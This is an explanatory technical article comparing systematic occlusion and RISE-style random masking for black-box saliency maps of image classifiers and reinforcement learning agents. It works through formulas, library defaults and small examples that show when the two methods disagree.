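# Black-box saliency maps: random masking compared with systematic occlusion

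## What does masking an input reveal about a black-box model?

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it matters to a chosen output of a model. For an image, the parts are pixels or small patches, and the map usually appears as a colored overlay. A black-box saliency map is made without looking inside the model, by hiding part of the input, running the model again, and recording how the output changes. Researchers make these maps for image classifiers, which label pictures, and for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to play games or control machines. Two long-standing ways to hide parts of the input are systematic occlusion, which covers one region at a time in a fixed order, and random masking, which covers many regions at once, repeats this with new combinations, and averages the results.

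Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give a typical example in *RISE*. They ran ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on a photograph of several sheep, and it gave "cow" a score high enough to need explaining. The score alone doesn't show which part of the picture produced it. By masking the photograph in many random combinations, they found that the "sheep" score depended on the white sheep and the "cow" score on a black one. They guessed that the training data contained few black sheep.

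In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) masked inputs to the chess engine Stockfish by removing pieces from the board one at a time and rerunning the engine. In one position, Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. Removing the white knight on a4, which protects the bishop, lowered the engine's rating of that move far more than its ratings of the alternatives. This is good evidence that the move depends on the knight, and the test required only the engine's numerical rating of each move.

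Both teams relied on black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines this as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyze the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, activations and gradients. Outsiders usually have only black-box access. The standard example in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) is a regulator or incident-response team that arrives after something has gone wrong. A query is one run of the model on one input.

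Saliency methods work best with an output that can change by small amounts, such as a class probability or the rating of a move. If a service returns only a label, hiding a region either flips the label or has no visible effect, and the map no longer shows degrees of importance. The 2024 taxonomy classifies access to sampling probabilities as "grey-box", one level above black-box. Work on saliency maps uses "black-box" more loosely and treats a numerical score as an ordinary output.

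### Putting something in the hole

Most models cannot run on an incomplete input. A classifier built for images of 224 by 224 pixels needs a number at every position, so, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out, removing a feature takes more than withholding it. Something has to fill the gap. The usual recipe is:

x' = m * x + (1 − m) * r

Here x is the original input, written as an array of numbers. The mask m has one number between 0 and 1 for each position. The replacement r fills the hidden parts, for example with black, gray or a blurred copy of the picture. The star means multiplication position by position, and x' is the masked input that goes to the model. It matches the original where m is 1, the replacement where m is 0, and a blend of the two where m is in between.

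The same mask can give the model different pictures, depending on the value that replaces the masked pixels. For example, suppose three pixels have brightness 200, 120 and 40, and the mask is 1, 0, 0.5. If the replacement value is black (0), the masked pixels are 200, 0 and 20. If it is a mid-gray of 128, they are 200, 128 and 84.

Masks rarely switch single pixels on and off. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that when pixels are masked independently, slight changes can make a classifier's score swing, and the number of possible masks is enormous. Random masking therefore starts from a coarse grid of square cells. On a 224-by-224 image, a 7-by-7 grid has cells of 32 by 32 pixels.

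The replacement value deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because every option adds something of its own to the image. A gray square adds new edges and a new color, and Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, note that it might even raise a classifier's confidence that the image contains an elephant. Blurring avoids the sharp edges, but a blurred patch still depends on the pixels it is supposed to hide, and Covert and colleagues observe that blurring fails to remove large smooth objects such as mountains. A generative model can instead fill the gap with plausible content, which keeps the image realistic but introduces a second model with its own errors.

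Even zero can mean different things as a replacement value. Many programmers first subtract the average training image from every input, so zero stands for an average pixel instead of black. In chess, the natural replacement for a piece is an empty square, but removing a piece can make some moves legal and others illegal, so Puri and colleagues compare only the moves that are legal both before and after the removal.

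An example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how much a score can depend on the replacement r. The model multiplies two numbers, so the input (1, 1) gives an output of 1. If r is (0, 0), hiding either number lowers the output to 0, and both look essential. If r is (1, 0), hiding the first number changes nothing, because its replacement equals the original. Sarpong and Commey use the example for two other attribution methods, but it applies directly to hiding one number at a time. Both results are correct, since each score measures a difference from a particular alternative input, and a reader cannot interpret the score without knowing that input.

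### One region at a time, or many at once

Zeiler and Fergus introduced systematic occlusion, which they called occlusion sensitivity, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to test whether a classifier locates an object or relies on its surroundings. They moved a gray square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. Random masking took its standard form five years later with RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation). Petsiuk and colleagues hid random combinations of grid cells and scored each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible.

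Covert and colleagues sorted 26 explanation methods by how each removes parts of the input, which behavior of the model it examines, and how it condenses the results into scores. In their classification, occlusion and RISE both set hidden parts to zero and examine a single prediction, and they differ only in how they compute scores. Occlusion scores a region by the effect of removing it alone from an otherwise complete input, while RISE scores a region by the mean output when that region is present and much of the rest may be missing. So if the two methods produce different maps for the same prediction, with the same replacement value and region size, the difference must come from the scoring or from sampling noise.

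Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes under a tiny change to each pixel, instead of hiding parts of the image. They use back-propagation, which carries derivatives from the output back through every layer, so they need the model's weights and activations. This is fast, and in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) obtained a map from a single backward pass. Someone with black-box access could approximate the derivatives by changing each input number slightly in turn, but a 224-by-224 color image contains 150,528 numbers, and each change would require a query.

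Raw gradient maps also tend to be noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes Grad-CAM as an alternative. It uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer, which gives a coarser but more class-specific map, but it also requires access to the model's internals. Greydanus and colleagues object that a step along the gradient usually leads away from realistic images, so it can be hard to say what the map means in terms of the scene. Masking at least makes a change that a person can see, although an image with a gray square in it isn't very realistic either.

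### The number a method aims at, and the number it gets

Dividing an image into 49 regions and covering them one at a time takes 50 queries, including one for the untouched image. If the model always returns the same output for the same input, the resulting scores are exact rather than estimated.

Random masking, unlike systematic occlusion, has too many possible masks to run them all. A 7-by-7 grid already allows 2^49, or about 563 trillion, patterns of visible and hidden cells. With unlimited queries, RISE would report a pixel's exact score, which is the model's average output over all the masks that leave the pixel visible, with each mask weighted by its probability. This score is the target quantity. In practice, Petsiuk and colleagues estimate it by averaging over a random sample of masks, and the procedure that produces the estimate is called an estimator.

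An estimate can miss its target because of bias or variance. Bias is the gap between the target and the average estimate over many runs. Variance is the mean squared distance of individual estimates from that average. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the scatter in the same units as the score. Suppose the target for a pixel is 0.40, and four runs with fresh masks give 0.37, 0.43, 0.37 and 0.43. Their average is 0.40, so these runs show no sign of bias. Each is off by 0.03, so the variance is 0.0009 and the standard deviation is 0.03. If another pixel has a target of 0.41, a single run could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

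More queries reduce the scatter, but slowly. Sarpong and Commey give the standard rate for a related sampling method that averages over random orderings of the features, in which the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The same rule holds for averages over independently drawn masks, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many queries.

Extra queries cannot improve the choice of quantity being estimated. If the replacement value makes the model's output misleading, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of a misleading number. Sarpong and Commey trace this point to an earlier framework, Quantitative Input Influence, which separated the question about influence from the procedure that estimates the answer. This distinction is easy to miss when looking at a smooth heat map, because smoothness is at best evidence of low variance.

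### From classifiers to agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each step it receives a state, which describes its situation, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a number that rates the immediate outcome. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which is trained to collect as much reward as possible over time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining such agents, some of which treat the agent as a black box.

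Three quantities describe how well an agent can expect to do. All of them rest on the return, the sum of future rewards, in which a discount factor γ usually makes later rewards count for less. In the notation of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), slightly simplified:

- The state value V(s) is the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy.
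- The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.
- The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), the gain from starting with action a compared with simply following the policy.

Suppose an agent moves up or down with equal probability, and "up" has a Q-value of 10 and "down" a Q-value of 6. The state value is 8, and the advantages are +2 and −2. If hiding part of the screen lowers both Q-values by 3, the state value drops to 5 and the advantages don't change. A map of the Q-value for "up" would mark the hidden part as important, but a map of the advantage would give it a score of zero. White's queen in the Stockfish position is a real example: removing it shifts the ratings of all moves by roughly the same amount, though it has no role in the trap. The choice of output to explain therefore matters much more for an agent than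 for a classifier, where the probability of the predicted label is the obvious candidate.

The available outputs depend on the agent. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates a Q-value for each action. An agent trained with the A3C algorithm outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the state value. The dueling architecture in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) computes state value and advantage separately and combines them into Q-values. The value outputs of all three are learned estimates, so a saliency map of a Q-value shows what the network's estimate depends on, and that estimate may be wrong.

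Most of the experiments use Atari 2600 video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave researchers a common interface to hundreds of these games, each designed to challenge human players. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), DQN was the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of them. The games suit saliency research because the state is a picture. Greydanus and colleagues fed their agents gray frames of 80 by 80 pixels, and a person can judge from such a frame whether a highlighted ball or paddle makes sense.

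Masking therefore needs little change to work on agents. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applies both occlusion and RISE to them, using a Q-value in place of the class probability. Researchers still use perturbation for newer questions, sometimes outside the black-box setting. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how a local blur affects a layer inside the network, which someone with only black-box access could not read.

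### Cost, noise and faithfulness

The number of queries a map needs matters when comparing the two methods, especially for agents, since a video of a game may need a separate map for every frame. Estimator variance, the scatter between repeated runs that comes from drawing different random masks, also matters. Systematic occlusion has none when the model is deterministic. Random masking can reduce it by using more queries, so it involves a trade-off between variance and the number of queries.

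Faithfulness is harder to measure. It is how well a map matches what the model's output depends on, which can differ from what a person would point to. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier outputs "car" because of the road, a faithful map highlights the road, but a comparison with a human-drawn box around the car would count this as a mistake. They concluded that a fair test should use the model's own responses to altered images. Such a test also has to remove pixels, so it needs its own replacement value.

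## How do the two methods build a saliency map?

Systematic occlusion has three settings: the size of the patch that covers part of the image, the stride (how far the patch moves between queries) and the replacement value. Random masking also needs a replacement value, but instead of a patch size and stride it has a grid size, a keep probability and a number of masks. All of these settings change the map, and software libraries use different values for them.

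### Sliding a patch across the image

Zeiler and Fergus explained occlusion in one paragraph and a figure, and gave neither a patch size nor a stride. Later programmers had to fill in the details. The usual procedure is:

1. Run the model on the untouched image x and record f(x), the output to explain.
2. Cover the top left corner with the patch, fill it with the replacement value, and run the model on the resulting image x'.
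3. Record the drop, f(x) − f(x').
4. Move the patch by one stride and repeat, going from left to right and top to bottom, until it has visited the whole image.
5. Turn the list of drops, one for each patch position, into a score for each pixel.

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the sweep this way. It also mentions a variant by Zhou and colleagues, who filled the patch with random pixel values instead of a single shade of gray.

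If the probability of "dog" is 0.9 for the whole photograph and 0.5 with the dog's face covered, the drop is 0.4. A drop of zero means that covering the region had no effect while everything else was visible. A negative drop means that covering the region raised the output, so the region was counting against the class.

Some versions leave out the subtraction in step 3. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability itself at each patch position, so important regions have low values. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* uses 1 − f(x'), following the software package tf-explain. This differs from the drop by the same constant at every position, so the ranking of regions doesn't change, and neither does the picture once the scores are rescaled to a common range. But a patch with no effect no longer scores 0. In the dog photograph, it would score 0.1. The shift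 can be much larger for a game-playing agent, because Q-values don't have to lie between 0 and 1. The same paper reports Pac-Man states with Q-values around 50, where a patch with no effect would score about −49.

The sweep can record any number the model produces. Zeiler and Fergus, who had access to the network's internals, also recorded the activity of the feature map that responded most strongly. On a photograph of a car, that feature map responded to the text on the car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. Both saliency maps came from the same sweep of the gray square, so a saliency map needs to be labeled with the output it explains.

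Step 5 has at least two common versions. One treats the drops as a small, coarse picture and enlarges it. For example, the method that Greydanus and colleagues designed for Atari agents computes a score at every r-th pixel, where r is the radius of the blurred circle. It then enlarges the result by bilinear interpolation, which fills each gap with a weighted average of the nearest computed values. The other version assigns each drop to every pixel under the patch. Captum, a PyTorch library of explanation methods, does this and averages the drops where patches overlap. If three patches cover a pixel and produce drops of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the pixel scores 0.4.

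Averaging is safer than adding, because the number of patches that cover a pixel varies. Pixels at the edge of an image usually lie under fewer patches than pixels in the middle, so a sum would make the edges look unimportant. According to the documentation of xaitk-saliency's *SlidingWindow*, coverage can also be uneven in the middle if the stride doesn't divide the patch size evenly. This is true of its defaults, a 50-by-50 patch and a stride of 20.

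Captum also requires the stride to be no larger than the patch, since a larger stride would leave strips of the image uncovered. If a patch extends past the edge of the image, the library crops it. Scores near the right and bottom edges may therefore come from smaller patches than the rest of the map, so it helps to check the patch sizes there before interpreting a pale border.

### What patch size and stride do to the map

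A strip of seven pixels is enough to show both effects. Suppose the output is 0.9 when pixel 4 is visible and 0.3 when it is hidden, and no other pixel matters. With Captum's averaging rule, three choices of patch width and stride give these maps:

| Patch width | Stride | Pixel 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
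| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

A wider patch spreads the score over the neighbors of the pixel that matters. With a stride of 1, the peak is still in the right place, because only pixel 4 lies under all the patches that lowered the output and under no others. With a stride of 3, the patches don't overlap, so pixels 4, 5 and 6 get the same score. Shifting all the patches by one pixel would change which pixels share a score with pixel 4.

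The single-pixel patch looks ideal here only because just one pixel matters in the example. A real classifier can use thousands of pixels to recognize a dog, so losing one will usually make almost no difference. PyTorch's *Model Interpretability using Captum* therefore recommends a patch big enough to change the object's appearance, and uses 45 by 45 pixels with a stride of 9. A patch that is too large loses detail, according to earlier experiments by Ancona and colleagues that Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) describe in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*. A very large patch may also cover two objects at once, in which case the drop can't show which one the model used.

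A smaller stride makes the map finer, but each patch position requires one query, and halving the stride in both directions roughly quadruples the number of positions. A smaller stride also doesn't remove the blur from a wide patch, as the second row of the table shows.

Occlusion has no standard patch size or stride. When Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with occlusion, they used a 64-by-64 patch, which hides about 8% of a 224-by-224 image, and a stride of 8, which gives 21 positions along each side. Fleuret's *Visualizing the processing in the input* shows maps made with a 32-by-32 patch and a stride of 2, and Captum moves the patch one pixel at a time by default. Different settings can produce quite different maps of the same prediction, so a published map should come with its patch size, stride and replacement value.

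### The score that RISE estimates

The RISE score of a pixel, the model's average output when that pixel is visible, has a compact formula. Let f(m) be the output when mask m hides part of the image, and let M be a mask drawn at random. For the moment, every mask value is either 0 or 1. The score of pixel i is:

S(i) = E[ f(M) | M(i) = 1 ]

E stands for the expected value, or long-run average, and the vertical bar means "given that". Petsiuk and colleagues reason that the output tends to be high when the mask keeps important pixels, so an important pixel should have a high average.

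Any single number can serve as f. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied RISE to an image-captioning model, with the probability of the next word as f, and obtained separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" from a photograph of a horse-drawn carriage.

Read literally, the definition seems to call for a separate batch of masks for every pixel, each batch keeping that pixel visible. A few lines of algebra show that one batch can serve all the pixels. The first step writes the expected value as a sum over every possible mask m:

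S(i) = Σ f(m) · P(M = m | M(i) = 1)

The last factor is a conditional probability, so it equals the probability that M equals m and keeps pixel i, divided by p, the probability that a random mask keeps pixel i.

The numerator has only two cases. If m hides pixel i, the numerator is 0, because M can't equal m and keep the pixel at the same time. If m keeps pixel i, the numerator is just P(M = m). Since m(i) is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, the expression m(i) · P(M = m) covers both. This gives:

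S(i) = (1/p) · Σ f(m) · m(i) · P(M = m)

The sum is now an average over all masks, in which those that hide pixel i contribute nothing. A random sample of masks M₁, M₂, …, M_N can estimate such an average:

S(i) ≈ (1 / (p · N)) · Σ f(M_k) · M_k(i), with k running from 1 to N

Random masking runs the model on N masked images, multiplies each mask by the model's output for that image, adds up the weighted masks and divides by pN. Each mask has a value for every pixel, so this produces the whole map at once.

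The divisor pN is the expected number of masks that keep a given pixel. With 8,000 masks and p = 0.5, it is 4,000. The actual number might be 3,950 or 4,060, so dividing by 4,000 adds a little noise to the score.

Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* departs from this formula by dividing by N and leaving out p, which halves every score at p = 0.5 but does not change the ranking. More importantly, it passes each class output through a sigmoid, which converts it to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other classes. Petsiuk and colleagues instead use the class probability, which falls when another class becomes more probable. The two programs can therefore produce different maps from the same model and masks.

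The same code produces a map for every class from one batch of queries. The classifier returns scores for all its classes in each query, so the program weights the same masks by each class's scores in turn, without running the model again. Occlusion can also produce all the maps from one batch if the user saves all the outputs.

### How RISE draws its masks

The formula works for any way of drawing masks that keeps each pixel with probability p. Petsiuk and colleagues use three steps, here with their numbers for a 224-by-224 image:

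1. **Draw a small random grid.** Each cell of a 7-by-7 grid independently becomes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
2. **Enlarge it.** Bilinear interpolation stretches the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, which makes each cell 32 pixels wide and leaves one cell's width to spare in each direction.
3. **Shift it.** The program cuts out a 224-by-224 window, starting at a random point up to 32 pixels from the top and left edges.

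The small grid avoids the erratic scores that come from masking pixels independently. It also cuts the number of possible masks from 2^50,176 to 2^49. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a larger space of masks needs a larger sample for a good estimate.

Bilinear interpolation makes the mask fade linearly from 1 at the center of a visible cell to 0 at the center of a hidden cell next to it. Copying each cell's value to all of its pixels would instead create hard edges that a classifier may respond to. The final map is also smooth because it is a weighted sum of these masks, so its smoothness is not evidence that the model treats neighboring pixels alike.

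Petsiuk and colleagues say they use the random shift for flexibility. Without it, the cell boundaries would fall in the same places in every mask. An object that straddled a boundary would often be half visible, while an object of the same size inside a single cell would usually be fully visible or fully hidden. The shift evens out this difference over many masks, but it can't make the cells smaller.

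According to Brunke and colleagues, Petsiuk's team multiplied the mask by an image that had already gone through the model's preprocessing. Hidden pixels in a standard implementation therefore take a color other than black. For the ResNet50 that Brunke's team used, that color is the average of the training images.

### Published settings

Petsiuk and colleagues used 7-by-7 grids, 224-by-224 images and p = 0.5 throughout. They drew 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older image classifier, and 8,000 for ResNet50. They say they chose the number of masks empirically. Brunke and colleagues complain that the paper doesn't justify the settings.

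Many users get these values by default anyway. The Facebook code defaults to 8,000 masks, a 7-by-7 grid and a keep probability of 0.5. Xplique, another explanation library, uses the same grid and keep probability but 4,000 masks. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* defaults to 1,000 masks and an 8-by-8 grid, and it tunes the keep probability automatically.

The grid works much like the patch size in occlusion. Brunke and colleagues tried grids from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 on photographs of Yorkshire terriers and pugs, and the finer grids produced more distinct peaks on the individual dogs. When the number of cells is fixed, their size depends on the image size. Seven cells across a 224-pixel image are each 32 pixels wide, but across a 448-pixel image they are 64 pixels wide, so the same setting may hide a dog's nose in one image and its whole head in another. xaitk-saliency's *RandomGrid* avoids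 this by fixing the cell size and changing the number of cells.

The keep probability p affects what a pixel's score measures as well as which masks are sampled. At p = 0.9 the score is an average over nearly complete images, while at p = 0.1 it is an average over mostly masked images. The two averages need not rank pixels in the same order. On a photograph of goldfish, Brunke and colleagues obtained different maps from different combinations of grid size and p.

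Anyone who changes p should check whether the program treats it as the probability of keeping a cell or of hiding it. The documentation in the Facebook code describes p as the probability of hiding a cell, but the code keeps a cell with probability p. Covert and colleagues also describe p as the probability of removal. The two probabilities are equal when p is 0.5, which may be why the confusion has persisted.

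### Masks that are neither 0 nor 1

Bilinear interpolation invalidates one step of the derivation. The numerator had two cases because a mask either kept pixel i or hid it. If the enlarged mask has the value 0.5 at pixel i, the pixel is only partly visible. Because M(i) is not 1, the true numerator is 0, but the formula uses m(i) · P(M = m), which is half of P(M = m).

Petsiuk and colleagues note that the masks are no longer binary after interpolation, but they keep the formula. What it then estimates is a weighted average of the outputs, in which each mask counts in proportion to how visible it leaves the pixel:

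S(i) = E[ f(M) · M(i) ] / E[ M(i) ]

This score is still sensible because the average mask value remains p. Interpolation only takes weighted averages of cells, and each cell has an average value of p. A model that always returned 0.3 would therefore still get an expected score of 0.3 at every pixel.

The numbers do change, however. Consider a pixel exactly halfway between two cells. At p = 0.5 its mask value is the average of two random cells, so it is 0 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Suppose the model's output simply equals the mask value at that pixel. The average output when the pixel is fully visible is 1. The weighted average is lower:

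(0.25 · 0² + 0.5 · 0.5² + 0.25 · 1²) / 0.5 = 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75

The gap of 0.25 would remain with unlimited queries, so it isn't sampling noise. The derivation from "average output when the pixel is visible" is therefore exact for binary masks but only approximate for the masks RISE uses. This may not matter much for reading a heat map, but it matters for interpreting a single score as the average output over images in which the pixel was visible.

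### One picture, two maps

A picture with only four cells is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose cell 1 shows a dog's face, cells 2 and 3 each show a paw, and cell 4 shows grass. The masks are binary, with no interpolation. The model's output for "dog" is:

f = 0.1 + 0.4 · m1 + 0.4 · (m2 OR m3)

The bracket equals 1 if at least one paw is visible and 0 otherwise. The output starts at 0.1, rises by 0.4 if the face is visible, and rises by another 0.4 whether one or both paws are visible. Grass has no effect. With the whole picture visible, the output is 0.9.

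Occlusion hides one cell at a time. Hiding the face lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.5, a drop of 0.4. Hiding either paw leaves the output at 0.9, because the other paw is enough, and hiding the grass doesn't change it either. The occlusion map is therefore 0.4 for the face and 0 for each paw and the grass.

For random masking, take p = 0.5, so that all 16 masks are equally likely. The output doesn't depend on the grass, so each row in this table stands for two masks, one with the grass visible and one with it hidden:

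| Face (m1) | First paw (m2) | Second paw (m3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Each cell's score is the average output over the masks that keep it:

- Face: (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.8
- First paw: (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.7
- Second paw: (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.7
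- Grass: all eight rows count, and their sum of 4.8 divided by 8 is 0.6

The map's values are 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The weighted-mask formula gives the same result. For the face, the model's outputs for the eight masks that keep it add up to 6.4, and dividing by pN = 0.5 · 16 = 8 gives 0.8.

These scores are the values RISE estimates, because the calculation used every mask. Suppose RISE drew only four masks instead, showing the face and second paw (output 0.9), the first paw and grass (0.5), the face and first paw (0.9), and the second paw and grass (0.5). Each cell is visible in two of them, so the divisor pN = 2 is exact. The estimates are 0.9 for the face, 0.7 for each paw and 0.5 for the grass. The order is correct, but the face and the grass are each off by 0.1. The grass estimate is too low because the grass never appeared with the face in this sample.

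### Why the grass scores 0.6

Every cell that the model ignores scores 0.6 rather than 0, whatever it contains, because RISE reports an average output and subtracts nothing from it. Whether the grass is visible has no bearing on whether the face or the paws are, so the average output with the grass visible is the same as the average over all masks, which is 0.6.

The other scores start from the same level. Let A be the average output when a cell is visible and B the average when it is hidden. The overall average is pA + (1 − p)B, and subtracting it from A leaves (1 − p)(A − B). So for binary masks:

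RISE score = overall average + (1 − p) · (A − B)

For the face, A is 0.8 and B is 0.4, which gives 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.8. A cell with no average effect on the output therefore scores the overall average, not zero. On average, cells above that score raise the output and cells below it lower the output.

On photographs this level varies widely. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020), which extends RISE to show the effect of masking with different colors, reports one map with scores from 0.016 to 0.023 and another with scores from 0.375 to 0.550. No fixed threshold could separate relevant from irrelevant pixels in both. Plotting programs often stretch each map over the full range of colors, so heat maps tend to hide the problem. The difference of 0.007 in the first map would then look as large as the difference of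 0.175 in the second.

Hatakeyama and colleagues propose reporting A − B instead. They prove that, with binary masks, a pixel scores exactly zero under this rule if keeping or hiding it never changes the output. The rule needs no extra queries. In the weighted sum, it replaces the weight M_k(i) / p with (M_k(i) − p) / (p(1 − p)).

For the four cells, the three ways of scoring give:

| Cell | Occlusion | RISE | A − B |
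|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| First paw | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Second paw | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Hatakeyama and colleagues call this "debiasing", although it doesn't correct bias in the statistical sense. With binary masks, RISE estimates its own target without bias, but that target includes an offset. To get the new score, subtract the model's average output over the sampled masks from the old score, then divide the result by 1 − p. The average and the divisor are the same for every pixel, so the new map ranks the pixels in the same order as the old one, even when the sample is small. However, zero and the sign of a score are now meaningful, so a reader can tell the grass from weak evidence.

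With the offset removed, occlusion and random masking give matching results for the face and the grass in this example. They still differ on the paws because occlusion hides only one paw at a time.

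## When do the two methods disagree?

In the four-cell picture, occlusion gave each paw a score of 0, while random masking gave it 0.2 with the offset removed. Both scores were exact, so more queries would not have changed them. They differ because occlusion tests a region with everything else visible, while random masking tests it with much of the picture hidden.

Whether these two quantities differ depends on how the model combines its evidence. To work this out, assume that masks are binary and that each cell stays visible independently with probability p. Let D be the score that Hatakeyama and colleagues propose:

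D = E[ f | cell kept ] − E[ f | cell hidden ]

The raw RISE score is then the overall average output plus (1 − p) · D. Because the cells are masked independently, D is the average change in output from revealing the cell, over random choices of which other cells are visible. The occlusion score is the change in output from revealing the cell when all the other cells are visible.

### When each cell adds a fixed amount

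In an additive model, each visible cell adds its own weight to the output, whatever the other cells do:

f = c + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

Hiding cell i removes wᵢ, so the occlusion score is wᵢ. In D, the other cells contribute the same average to both terms and cancel out, which also leaves wᵢ. The raw RISE score is:

S(i) = [c + p · (sum of all weights)] + (1 − p) · wᵢ

The term in brackets is the overall average, which is the same for every cell. For example, if c is 0.1, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and p is 0.5, the raw scores are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. Subtracting the average, 0.55, and dividing by 0.5 recovers the weights. If the two methods rank the cells of an additive model differently, the cause must be sampling noise.

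Image classifiers are rarely additive, partly because their output is usually a probability. When the probability is already close to 1, further evidence can hardly raise it. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) mentions that a method can explain the log-odds instead, which are log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. Log-odds have no upper limit, so explaining them can remove a disagreement entirely.

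Suppose the log-odds are −2 when neither of two cells is visible, and each visible cell adds 4. On the log-odds scale, both methods give each cell a score of 4. The probabilities are 0.12 with no cell visible, 0.88 with one and 0.998 with both. On the probability scale, each cell therefore has an occlusion score of 0.12 but a D of 0.44 at p = 0.5.

### When any one cell is enough

Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of k cells is visible, and 0 if all k are hidden. If k is 2 or more, the output stays at 1 when any single cell is hidden, so occlusion gives every cell a score of 0.

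For random masking, the output is always 1 when the cell is kept. When the cell is hidden, the output is 0 only if the other k − 1 cells are hidden too, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1). So:

D = 1 − [1 − (1 − p)^(k−1)] = (1 − p)^(k−1)

The paws are an example of this, with k = 2. At p = 0.5 the formula gives D = 0.5, and multiplying by a paw's value of 0.4 gives 0.2. D falls to 0.25 with three interchangeable cells and to about 0.03 with six. Random masking detects interchangeable cells, but the signal weakens as their number grows.

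This can change which cell looks most important. Take the model f = 0.1 + 0.2 · m1 + 0.7 · (m2 OR m3). Occlusion scores the three cells 0.2, 0 and 0, so cell 1 comes first. At p = 0.5, D is 0.2, 0.35 and 0.35, so cell 1 comes last. Covert and colleagues similarly warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated features even though the group matters.

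### When the model needs every cell

In the opposite case, the output is 1 only if all k cells are visible. Hiding any one of them lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each cell the full effect of 1. With random masks, the output is 0 whenever the cell is hidden. When the cell is kept, the output is 1 only if the other k − 1 cells are also visible, so:

D = p^(k−1)

With three cells and p = 0.5, D is again 0.25, whether the cells are indispensable or interchangeable, while occlusion gives 1 for indispensable cells and 0 for interchangeable ones. The raw RISE scores differ because the overall average is 0.125 in the model with indispensable cells and 0.875 in the model with interchangeable ones. But in both models each relevant cell scores 0.125 above the background, so heat maps scaled to the full color range would look the same.

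Occlusion can't distinguish three cells that are all required for the output from one cell that determines the output alone, because each of these cells scores 1. It also can't distinguish interchangeable cells from irrelevant background, because they all score 0.

### The keep probability as a dial

Changing p moves D between two extremes. This table gives the exact scores for three cells. The additive model has three equal weights that add up to 1:

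| Model | One cell shown alone | D at p = 0.1 | D at p = 0.5 | D at p = 0.9 | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Any one is enough | 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |
| All are needed | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 |

D approaches the occlusion score as p approaches 1, because almost every other cell is visible. As p approaches 0, almost every other cell is hidden, and D approaches the effect of showing one cell of an otherwise hidden picture. Covert and colleagues describe showing one feature alone as essentially the reverse of removing one.

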